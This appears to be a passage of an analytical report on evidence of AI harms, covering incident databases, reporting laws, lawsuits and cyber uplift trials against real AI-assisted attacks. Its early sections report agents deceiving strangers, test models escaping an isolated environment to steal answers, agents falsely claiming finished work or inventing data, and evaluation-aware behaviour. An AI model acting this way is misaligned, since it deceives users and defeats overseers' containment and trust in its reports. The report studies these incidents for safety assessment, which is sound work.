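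Experts disagree about what the agents did wrong. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American, in *AI agents went rogue again*, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Schneier (2026) read the published prompt and concluded, in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, that the models had found loopholes without breaking any rules. AISI confirms that it had not specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people online, but it had not told them to deceive people either. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that the behaviour must be hard to remove, because it appears in several companies' models despite their enormous financial incentives to prevent it. These views are compatible, because an agent can follow the letter of its instructions and still mislead a stranger.

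In another evaluation that month, OpenAI models that should have stayed in an isolated test environment broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to their test, The Decoder reports. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in these and similar cases was a lack of monitoring. That fits METR's finding, but it also means that organisations with strong reasons to watch their agents closely had not done so.

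### Telling deception from error

AISI can't yet tell when its agents treated the people they contacted as real and when they treated them as part of a fictional test. Most of these records have the same problem. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome, and distinguishes it from a conditioned response. For example, a dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden. Its owner wrongly concludes that it needs the toilet, but the dog may have no notion of what the owner thinks.

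One way to tell whether a behaviour is deceptive or just a habit is to change the situation. If a dog keeps whining in the same way when its owner is plainly sceptical, it is probably repeating a habit. Researchers can test a model similarly by changing what it knows about the people it is dealing with and checking whether its false statements change to match. Smith and colleagues caution that the model may instead be playing a role the prompt suggested, or that the prompt may have changed what the model treats as true, in which case its false statement could be sincere.

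Someone reading only a screenshot can't tell why Claude Opus 4.6 confirmed twice that it had saved the files. It might have lost track of what it had done, learned in training to report success whether or not it had succeeded, or been trying to keep the user from finding out that it hadn't, and all three would produce the same words. With the full record and a copy of the original setup, an investigator could check whether the model had received an error message, and whether it gave the same answer when the user was about to look in the folder.

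A model's confession is also poor evidence of why it acted, because a sycophantic model may agree with an accusation even when it is false. One coding agent invented data to make a bug look fixed and, after the user confronted it, said it had done this "so you'd stop being angry". Reasoning that a model writes down before it acts is better evidence, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues warn that such reasoning doesn't always reflect what drives the output. They place more weight on incidents where the actions themselves were covert.

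*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that incident reports rely largely on public data, which leaves out sensitive but useful material such as an agent's reasoning and browser history. METR has called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents.

Some losses can be explained without deception. In a July 2026 case in the AI Incident Database, an agent reportedly got a folder path wrong and deleted a user's files. In another case in the database from the same week, an agent cleaning up after a software test wiped a table of users because the test settings pointed to the live database. The loss is the same whether an agent errs or deceives, so a count of realized harm can include both. But deception can make recovery harder, because a user who learns of a mistake at once can often restore a backup, while one who has received false assurances may not look until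 the backup is gone.

### Comparison with staged tests

Some behaviours known from staged tests also occur in real use, when nobody has set up a situation to provoke them, so contrived scenarios can't be the whole explanation. In the reported incidents, agents claimed to have finished work they had not done, invented results and found ways around restrictions. The incident with the unsaved files closely resembles DecepEval's example of an agent reporting a failed download as complete.

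Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no case in posts on X of a model deliberately underperforming on a test or pretending to share its developers' aims during training. They say this is because these behaviours occur during testing and training, so their absence from the posts is not evidence that models don't do these things.

The posts are also a poor way to check the results of tests in which a model helps its user deceive someone else, such as the scenario with Marcus and his investors. People post about agents that have wronged them, but a founder whose agent falsified the accounts at his request has no reason to publish the transcript, and the investors never see it.

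The posts also cannot show how often any behaviour occurs. At the rate measured in OpenAI's logs, GPT-5.4 would misstate or invent tool results about 2,070 times in a million replies. That is three times the number of incidents Shaffer Shane and colleagues found across all models in five months. Under their definition, many of those replies would be ordinary errors, but the comparison suggests that only a small share of such behaviour is reported on X.

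Evaluation awareness can also affect behaviour in real use. Shaffer Shane and colleagues report several cases in which a model mistook an ordinary conversation for a test and adjusted its answers. In one, Gemini's written reasoning included a plan to agree with the user's good points to look objective. The researchers nevertheless argue that evaluation awareness can't have distorted their observations, because the incidents took place outside tests.

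Tests for deception would also miss much of the damage that users reported. An agent that openly deletes the wrong drive has not deceived anyone, so a deception benchmark would not record a failure.

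## Incident databases, mandatory reports and lawsuits

Incident databases draw mainly on news reports, so they cover harms that users seldom post about, such as fraud, car crashes and deaths. The two largest sources used in this research are the AI Incident Database, whose editors decide what to include, and the OECD's monitor, which is compiled by software.

### How the databases record events

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and editors decide whether it describes an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires a specific event, an identifiable AI system, actual or narrowly avoided harm, and adequate evidence. Editors also consider whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system (the "but-for" test). A chatbot's wrong answer usually doesn't qualify if nobody relied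 on it, and neither does an error that stays inside a test. A near miss qualifies only if something outside the system prevented the harm, such as a worker cutting the power to a dangerous robot.

When a new article, lawsuit or regulator's finding concerns an event already in the database, editors add it to the existing record. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) put the number of reports at 6,173 in May 2026. By mid-November, the highest incident number on the home page was 1828. These numbers don't measure how much harm occurred. Incident 1824 is a romance scam in Taiwan that allegedly cost more than 20,000 people at least US$28 million, while in incident 1825 a self-driving bus hit a stone wall in Japan without injuring anyone.

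Incident 1828 came from a safety evaluation. AI agents run by the testing firm Trajectory Labs tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated staff. This presumably counted as an incident because the agents reached people and systems outside the test.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is much larger, with about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026. Software collects news articles, links those about the same event, and generates a label and an explanation for each event. The total combines harm with warnings about harm. One incident listed on 2 December was a new lawsuit with an unproven claim that OpenAI had copied data. The hazards listed that day included Elon Musk's warning that AI could cause human extinction, which hardly fits the OECD's own definition of a hazard because a warning is not an event.

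Duplicates can also inflate incident counts. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the monitor for US cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about the problem in general, 1 case remained for 2024 and 3 for 2025.

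### How recorded harms arise

Hoffmann identified six mechanisms in the AI Incident Database, of which the first three are intentional:

- **Harm by design:** a developer builds a system to do harm, such as an app that makes fake nude images of real people.
- **Misuse:** a user does harm with a system that its developer built for something else.
- **Attacks:** someone exploits a weakness in an AI system.
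- **AI failures:** the system makes errors, breaks down or produces biased results.
- **Failures of human oversight:** the people supervising a system don't correct it.
- **Integration harm:** a system works as intended but does damage where it is used, as when Starbucks' scheduling software gave staff unpredictable hours.

AI failures were the most common mechanism in a random sample of 200 incidents, with 89 cases. Another 48 were either misuse or harm by design, but Hoffmann could not tell which because too little was known about the AI system. The difference matters for safety testing because better refusals can make a general chatbot harder to misuse but do nothing about a tool built for fraud.

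Tests on the model alone also miss failures of oversight. In one case, voice recognition software flagged 97% of recordings from an English test as possible cheating. Human reviewers declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the UK government cancelled thousands of visas. An evaluation of the software could have exposed its absurd results, but it could not have shown that reviewers would accept many of them.

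Hoffmann concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities. She infers this from the many cases involving simple, single-purpose systems rather than from a calculated correlation. The cases are good evidence that weak systems can do serious damage. Much more capable models had not existed for long enough to produce many incidents, so the cases provide little evidence about their dangers.

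### Recorded harms and developers' tests

Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted the 148 records that the database added between May and July 2026 into ten groups:

| Type of incident | New records |
|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 |
| Political influence | 25 |
| Errors in legal filings, journalism and other formal records | 19 |
| Self-driving cars, robots and other physical systems | 18 |
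| Sexual images and abuse | 12 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 |
| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or other personal risks | 11 |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 |
| Government decisions and civil rights | 8 |
| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 |

None of these groups concerns biological or chemical weapons, which are the subject of most of the uplift trials described earlier. Developers still have good reason to test for these weapons, because the first successful attack could kill a great many people. But the tests leave large gaps in their coverage of common harms. For fraud, for example, harm benchmarks measure whether a chatbot refuses to help, but many scammers use voice cloning or fake video instead.

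The mix also depends on where the editors look. After seeing reports of fake election videos in Kosovo, Atherton searched the local news for earlier cases. At least 14 of the 25 political records concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. His previous batch of 109 records also included older events, found through searches of Balkan news. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

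### Testing safeguards on documented failures

Recorded failures can also serve as test material. In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 incidents and selected 68 problematic chatbot conversations whose text was largely public. They wrote a corrected version of each conversation, then ran both versions through ten moderation systems (filters that flag unsafe text). For comparison, they gave three general-purpose models the conversations and a description of ten types of failure.

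| System | Failures flagged (of 68) | Corrected versions flagged (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 | 12 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 61 | 5 |

The table gives counts because the paper's "false positive rates" are false alarms as a share of all alarms, not of corrected conversations. LLM Guard, for example, has a published rate of 40% but flagged just over half of the corrected conversations.

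Most filters missed many of the failures, partly because the most common problem was false information, which a filter can't detect without access to the facts. Even so, the results may overstate how well some filters did. Filters that couldn't process a whole conversation checked both the user's and the chatbot's messages in the failed versions, but only the chatbot's in the corrected ones. A filter could therefore be counted as detecting a failure when it had flagged only an offensive question from the user. The general-purpose models did much better, but GPT-4o had also drafted the corrected versions, and the models' training data may have included some of the more famous failures.

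Le Jeune and colleagues at the company Giskard AI studied harm to businesses that deploy chatbots. The main harm was to the company's reputation in almost 90% of cases and was financial loss in only two. In one of those two, Google's parent company lost $100 billion in value after Google's chatbot Bard made a factual error in a promotional video. The study is therefore better evidence about reputational harm to companies than about injury to users.

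### Rising counts and falling rates

Recorded incidents increased by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, Booth (2026) reported in TIME. But people were also using AI much more. According to figures cited by Mengesha and colleagues, ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 140 million to 300 million during 2024 alone. A count of incidents depends on three things:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms recorded

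Suppose a database records 100 incidents in a year with 10 million chatbot conversations, and 200 the next year, when there are 30 million. The recorded rate has fallen by a third, from 10 incidents per million conversations to 6.7. If the database captures the same share of cases each year, the average conversation has become safer, even though twice as many people have been harmed.

That share may change too, so the same count of incidents can be consistent with either a fall or a rise in the rate of harm. If growing press interest raised the share from 10% to 20%, the true number of harms stayed at 1,000 and the rate fell by two-thirds. If journalists lost interest and the share dropped from 10% to 5%, harms rose from 1,000 to 4,000 and the rate increased by a third.

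Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how often US users sought support from chatbots for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and how often the chatbot responded harmfully. They put the number of such conversations at about 4 million in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. By their estimate, the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 ones. The number of harmful conversations therefore increased about 1.7-fold, while the proportion of conversations that were harmful fell by roughly 45% in relative terms.

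The estimates in millions count bad replies rather than injuries, and they are not credible as absolute numbers. Mengesha and colleagues took the failure rates from OpenAI's test of deliberately difficult conversations and applied them to all conversations of this kind. They also assumed that OpenAI's late-2025 figure of 0.15% of weekly users showing signs of suicidal planning held for both years and for every major chatbot. The trend is more plausible because some of these errors affect both years equally, but their simulation gave only a 59% probability that use had risen while the rate of harm had fallen.

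Self-driving cars have a much better denominator, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report each collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these collision reports with the AI Incident Database. The database had at most 4 incidents a month, while the mandatory reports reached 22. The two monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.12). Journalists' choices about what to cover may not explain all of the mismatch, because the database also includes crashes outside California and crashes of cars with a human driver in charge.

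News reports also appeared an average of 170 days after the event, so recent months can look safer than they were. The records added between May and July 2026 include a wrongful arrest from 2021. Allowing for a delay of up to six months did not produce a significant correlation.

Abraham and colleagues found that the number of incidents stayed flat from late 2020 to late 2024, while the rate per mile appeared to fall. They attribute the number of incidents to wider deployment rather than worsening safety. But the fall in the rate was not statistically significant (P = 0.27), so these data don't establish that the cars became safer. A small number of incidents can leave the trend uncertain even with a good denominator.

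MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes using language models to sort the database's incidents by type of risk and severity. This makes the records easier to compare, but the models use only the published accounts, so they can't supply facts those accounts leave out.

### What companies must report

The new laws on AI incidents make much less information public than California's rules for self-driving cars do. The EU's AI Act requires providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. It requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic" risks to report to the EU's AI Office.

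As enacted, the Act gives providers of high-risk systems up to 15 days to report a serious incident, with shorter deadlines for deaths and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Mengesha and colleagues point out that no one has to combine or publish the reports, and that the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms most people consider serious.

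California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a handful of leading developers to report catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. They have 15 days to notify the state's Office of Emergency Services, but only 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger. New York's similar RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline.

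Neither state requires developers to publish their incident reports. California's emergency office must produce an anonymised annual summary starting in 2027. Even a complete set of reports would cover very little of the harm in the news-based databases. For example, one person's suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot would probably not meet SB 53's threshold.

Companies also have a reason to keep their records of accidents and malfunctions private. McGregor observes that this information helps companies make better products but can expose them to liability. He suggests that governments start with their own AI systems, since they use many and have a direct interest in knowing how those systems fail.

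### Lawsuits and medical evidence

Lawsuits can force companies to disclose some of this information. The family in a wrongful-death case knows the outcome, which conversation logs rarely show. Through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, the family can also obtain internal test results, staff warnings and the whole conversation. News reports rarely include the whole conversation, but it matters because some of these users confided in chatbots over thousands of messages, and safeguards can weaken in long conversations. One alarming reply may also look different if the chatbot had repeatedly urged the user to get help.

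However, a lawsuit begins with one side's allegations. The cases in Atherton's roundup include a man in California whose delusions GPT-4o allegedly reinforced before he attempted suicide, and a web developer in Montreal who died by suicide after conversations in which OpenAI allegedly failed to intervene. At least 10 of the 11 titles in the chatbot group include a word such as "allegedly" or "reportedly". One of the 11 cases concerns an AI-generated video, not a chatbot. The evidence is firmer for several of the faulty legal filings, where courts themselves identified the AI-generated citations. Judges can look up whether a cited case exists, whereas no similar check can establish what caused a suicide.

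A settlement may leave the cause undecided too. Atherton and McGregor instruct editors to keep calling the wrongdoing alleged if a company settles without admitting it. The OECD's automated monitor uses a looser standard, and listed Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement on the grounds that the settlement confirms that harm occurred. Even a verdict against a chatbot company would establish only what the court found about that company's conduct and that user. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, a study of more than 750 incidents, concludes that some uncertainty in incident reporting is unavoidable.

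Medical records can help establish the cause. In a case report, a clinician can describe whether the delusions began before the patient used the chatbot, whether she had stopped sleeping or taken drugs, and whether she recovered after she stopped using it. If the delusions came first, the chatbot may have made them worse but did not start them. The evidence that the chatbot caused the illness is stronger if a patient with no psychiatric history became ill after weeks of heavy use and her delusions repeated claims the chatbot had introduced. But heavy use can also be an early symptom of mania, so the order of events is not always conclusive.

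Neither a court case nor a case report can show how common such harm is. According to figures cited by Mengesha and colleagues, about 150 million people in the US were using ChatGPT each week in December 2025. The US suicide rate is about 14 per 100,000 people a year. If these users were typical of the population and ChatGPT had no effect on them, about 21,000 would still die by suicide each year, and some would have discussed it with ChatGPT. A death after such a conversation therefore doesn't by itself show that the chatbot contributed.

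A real effect could also be hard to detect. If ChatGPT increased these users' risk by 1%, it would cause about 210 additional deaths a year, too few to stand out in national statistics. Lawsuits would reveal only cases in which relatives found the conversations and decided to sue, and would leave out people whom a chatbot had persuaded to seek help.

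## Cyber trials compared with recorded attacks

Cyberattacks are the best case for comparing trials with real events. Volunteers can legally break into a practice network, which is much closer to the real crime than growing harmless cells is to making a biological weapon. Between September 2025 and December 2026, researchers also completed several tests of AI agents working alone, while companies and governments recorded attacks that used AI.

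### RAND's trial with chatbots

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps non-expert attackers. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues ran a trial from September 2025 to January 2026 and reported it in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026). The 157 participants ranged from novices to people with some background in cybersecurity. Half were randomly given access to AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half had no AI.

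The trial used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the aim is to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden piece of text. These covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The challenges formed three attack chains, each covering an attack from start to finish.

At every skill level, most of the estimated effects of AI on completing a chain were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues treat this as limited evidence that novices gain more. If half the participants were novices, each group had only about 39 of them, and the margin of error on the 18 points would be roughly 20 points either way, so the true effect could be anything from a slight loss to a gain of almost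 40 points.

Almost nobody completed the harder attack chains, with or without AI. The chatbots of 2025 evidently could not get a typical participant through a difficult attack in eight hours, but this result can't show how much closer the chatbots brought people to succeeding.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. This help could matter outside a trial even if it rarely decides whether an attack succeeds, because someone who would have given up in the first hour may keep trying for weeks. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. Neither speedup was statistically significant, and both compare only people who finished, who may have differed between the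 groups.

Refusals slowed participants down. Half of those with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-up messages. An attacker using an open model with weak safeguards would lose much less time, so the trial may understate how much equally capable models could help such a person.

### The same challenges with agents

RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026 and a very different result four weeks later. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Claude Code runs commands itself, whereas a chatbot leaves the user to carry out its advice.

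It solved every challenge in less than an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge, and they stepped in only when a process got stuck. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out complex attacks that novices and fairly advanced users could not carry out in 2025.

However, no novices took part in this second study. The researchers already knew the challenges, and a novice might not notice that a process had stalled. The researchers' interventions were so minor that the conclusion is probably right for the challenges themselves, but a trial with novices would be better evidence. At least one result also did not come from a fresh start, because one model built on progress another had already made on the target, which saved time and money.

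The retest changed both the models and the way they were used, so it can't show which mattered more. The models had improved. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, it would have roughly tripled between August 2025, when the trial's models were current, and April 2026. It is unknown whether a chatbot with the newer models would also have got novices through the harder chains.

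Contests provide some evidence on how people use agents. *Skill or Shortcut?* (2026) analyses six years of data from student competitions run by Carnegie Mellon University. In 2026 the median time to a first solution of a hard challenge was five minutes, which suggests that many students were handing the problem to an AI system. Kearns, Jones and colleagues warn in the paper that students can now get the right answer without learning the skill.

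Contests also suggest that experts may gain more from AI than beginners, the opposite of what RAND found on its easiest chain. Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not, according to SecurityBrief UK. Teams with agents completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks overall, and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams. The teams were not randomly assigned. Still, both this pattern and RAND's could be real, because a chatbot can teach a beginner things that an expert already knows, while an expert can direct an agent better than a beginner can.

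### A hardened network

AISI tests agents on "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

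The hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, so a model has to find a route that the designers did not intend. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with an unrelated technical fault stopping its twelfth. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI had expected the range to last "for a lot longer".

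Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 75%, but the test conditions are a larger source of uncertainty than chance. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), cautions that the results don't reflect performance with safeguards on. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching. The fastest run cost about $50 in computing and took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and defenders at a real company would have that long to notice the intruder and cut off its access.

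A different set of tests shows a smaller improvement. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The change on Zero Energy may look so abrupt partly because a range requires success at every stage. Suppose an attack has ten steps and a model gets one try at each. With a 70% chance of success at every step, it would complete the attack 3% of the time, and with a 97% chance, 74% of the time. A moderate gain in reliability can therefore take a model from almost always failing to usually succeeding, both in a test and in a real attack.

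In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that the NCSC responded to AISI's result by calling on organisations to reassess their resilience now. The advice is sensible given the risk of future attacks, but the test is not evidence that anyone has used these models to break into a company.

### What Anthropic saw in banned accounts

Victims of a cyberattack see the damage but often can't tell what tools the attacker used. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Guru, Moix and Klein analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. There is little doubt that these people used AI, because Anthropic had records of what they did with it. However, an AI company that can see an attacker's requests often can't see the resulting damage.

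Most of these accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks. Claude helped 69% of them develop tools, mainly malicious software, while only 6.5% used it to move between computers inside a network they had entered. Four-fifths used Claude Code, so working with an agent was already normal among these accounts while RAND was testing chatbots.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The score adds the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution, and the observed or potential impact, so an account can score highly even if nobody has identified a victim. Guru and colleagues designed it this way to flag dangerous help early, and they state that it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. The increase therefore reflects a rise in worrying use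 but doesn't measure how much harm followed.

They also acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase. The sample includes only the 832 accounts for which investigators had enough detail, so it would change if they became able to find more. The median number of techniques per account stayed at 16, which is evidence against investigators having simply recorded more about each account in the second half. But they may still have got better at catching the more dangerous attackers. The data also can't show how common such attackers are among Claude's users, since the sample leaves out everyone Anthropic failed to catch and many of those it caught.

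One case involved realized harm. In November 2025, two months into RAND's trial, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that had compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The attackers used Claude Code to carry out large parts of the operation with little human intervention. They received the maximum risk score of 100, although dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many techniques. Guru and colleagues attribute the higher score to the way the attackers had automated the whole sequence. A trial in which novices consult a chatbot would not have measured this danger, even at the time.

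### Reports of a rise since September

On 22 September 2026, Alexander Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but attacks had not risen comparably. On 3 November, Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reported that experts had still not seen exploitation rise to match the surge in discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

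These statements are compatible. Victims take time to report an attack, and investigators take time to work out which tools the attacker used. AI-assisted attacks can also become much more common with little change in the total number of attacks, if they replace attacks that people would otherwise have carried out by hand.

The NCSC relied on incidents that organisations had reported. The attackers used software that lets an AI model plan and run an attack, and that was designed for authorised security testing. They combined it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the effects ranged from outages to the compromise of whole systems. These are realized harms, but "marked" is not a number, so the statement can't be converted into a rate or a total loss.

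According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the NCSC found that AI tools mainly helped attackers by working faster than people, searching more exhaustively and costing little to run at scale. But none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the tools gave the typical attacker no new capability. The attacks also generate a lot of activity that defenders can detect. The NCSC believes that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

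An attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina closely resembles RAND's retest, since in both cases the instructions were rudimentary and the agent did the technical work. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference that the attacker had chosen the target and asked a model to find a way in, without telling it how. According to Johnson's account, the agent found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes. The simple instructions don't prove that the attacker was a novice, since an expert might also delegate the tedious part.

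Japan has a count of breaches, but AI's part in them is less certain. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is at least seven times the spring's daily rate. AI is suspected in many of these cases, but a breach report is evidence that someone got in, and usually doesn't show how they planned it. A single attack could also produce dozens of reports if it hit a company that stores data for many others.

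On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). Martin reports that an earlier FBI alert concerned one of the tools the NCSC had identified, and that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. The December warning is good evidence that such campaigns exist, but a campaign can target a power company without cutting off its customers.

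Governments have also attributed individual attacks to AI. In *Security companies are turning away would-be clients*, Kobie (2026) reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said attackers had used AI against the Department for Work and Pensions in November, and that Canada's government blamed AI-assisted attacks for disruption to its digital infrastructure. Such statements are hard for outsiders to assess because they may draw on evidence that the governments can't publish.

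### Was the trial wrong?

The order of events is easier to see with the tests and the attacks side by side:

| Date | Trials and tests | Recorded attacks |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 to January 2026 | RAND's participants work with chatbots | Anthropic discloses espionage carried out with an agent |
| April 2026 | Agents can solve RAND's challenges, and a model completes AISI's weaker network | No general rise reported |
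| May and June 2026 | RAND publishes the trial, then the retest | Anthropic reports riskier use among banned accounts |
| September to November 2026 | | The NCSC sees a marked rise, and breach reports surge in Japan |
| December 2026 | AISI reports that two models have solved Zero Energy | The FBI warns of campaigns against critical infrastructure |

RAND's 2025 trial measured something narrow: how much the chatbots of the time helped people with limited skills complete a set task. Nothing in the later attacks shows that this was the wrong thing to measure. The result was imprecise but probably about right, though it was already out of date when RAND published it. Anyone who took it in June as an estimate of what AI could do for attackers would have been badly misled. RAND's retest corrected it before the rise that the NCSC reported.

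The timing of the rise fits the spread of cheaper models. In a comparison published in 2026, AISI found that leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. With that lag, open models would have caught up by November at the latest with the agents RAND tested in April. This is only a match in timing, and Loui observed many attackers using older models whose safeguards are easy to overcome. The software that turns a model into an attacking agent may therefore have mattered as much as the model. AISI also warns that its estimate of the lag doesn't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in capability, so it can't be used to predict when an open model could solve Zero Energy.

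Even a perfectly accurate trial of this kind would have missed part of the rise, because a trial gives each participant a fixed target. A criminal can try thousands of organisations and needs only a few to have left something unpatched. The number of successful attacks depends on three things:

successful attacks = attackers × attempts per attacker × success rate per attempt

RAND's trial measured the success rate per attempt. Suppose AI lets an attacker try 20 organisations a week instead of two, while her success rate stays at 5%. The uplift ratio is 1, but she now succeeds on average once a week instead of once every ten weeks. The NCSC's description of cheap, fast and persistent attacks on familiar weaknesses suggests that much of the change came from the number of attempts.

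RAND's retest suggests that beginners can now carry out attacks that used to require skill, but it is still unclear whether they are doing so, because the published accounts of the autumn attacks rarely establish who the attackers were. Guru and colleagues found that an account holder's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score. This could mean that AI makes up for a lack of skill, or that the most skilled attackers hide their work well and Anthropic observes only part of it.

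RAND's two studies and AISI's ranges test only attackers, although AI also helps defenders find and fix flaws. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include human defenders, but concede that these tests would cost much more and that the results would depend on the defenders' skill. For now, attackers probably benefit more. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An expert panel convened by the US National Academies reached a similar view of the near term in *AI will elevate near-term cybersecurity risks*, reasoning that AI reduces the time, expertise and effort an attack requires.

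### Other explanations for the rise

Better detection could account for part of the rise the NCSC reported. Once investigators learn to recognise the traces that attacking tools leave, they will attribute more incidents to AI even if attackers' behaviour hasn't changed. Better detection doesn't explain Japan's figures as easily, because the regulator counts breaches whether or not anyone has identified the tools. The NCSC has firmer evidence that attackers used AI, while Japan has firmer evidence that breaches increased, and neither has firm evidence of both.

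Attacks were also increasing before these agents existed. Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week* reports that the NCSC dealt with 204 such attacks in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before. A similar rise in 2026 could therefore happen without AI agents. Criminals had also begun to rely more on software flaws. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* reports that Verizon's annual study of data breaches found that attackers got in through such flaws in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier. Anthropic's June report mentions the Verizon study, so this change also came before the autumn.

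AI could also have caused attacks in which the attacker never used it. Martin reports that by November major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, partly because AI finds them quickly. A patch protects those who install it, but attackers can also use it to locate the flaw in systems that haven't been updated. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), from a company that sells security products, describes a flaw that attackers exploited within 24 hours after code demonstrating it was published. Studies of attackers' use of chatbots would not detect this effect, because the attackers learn about the flaws from defenders' announcements.

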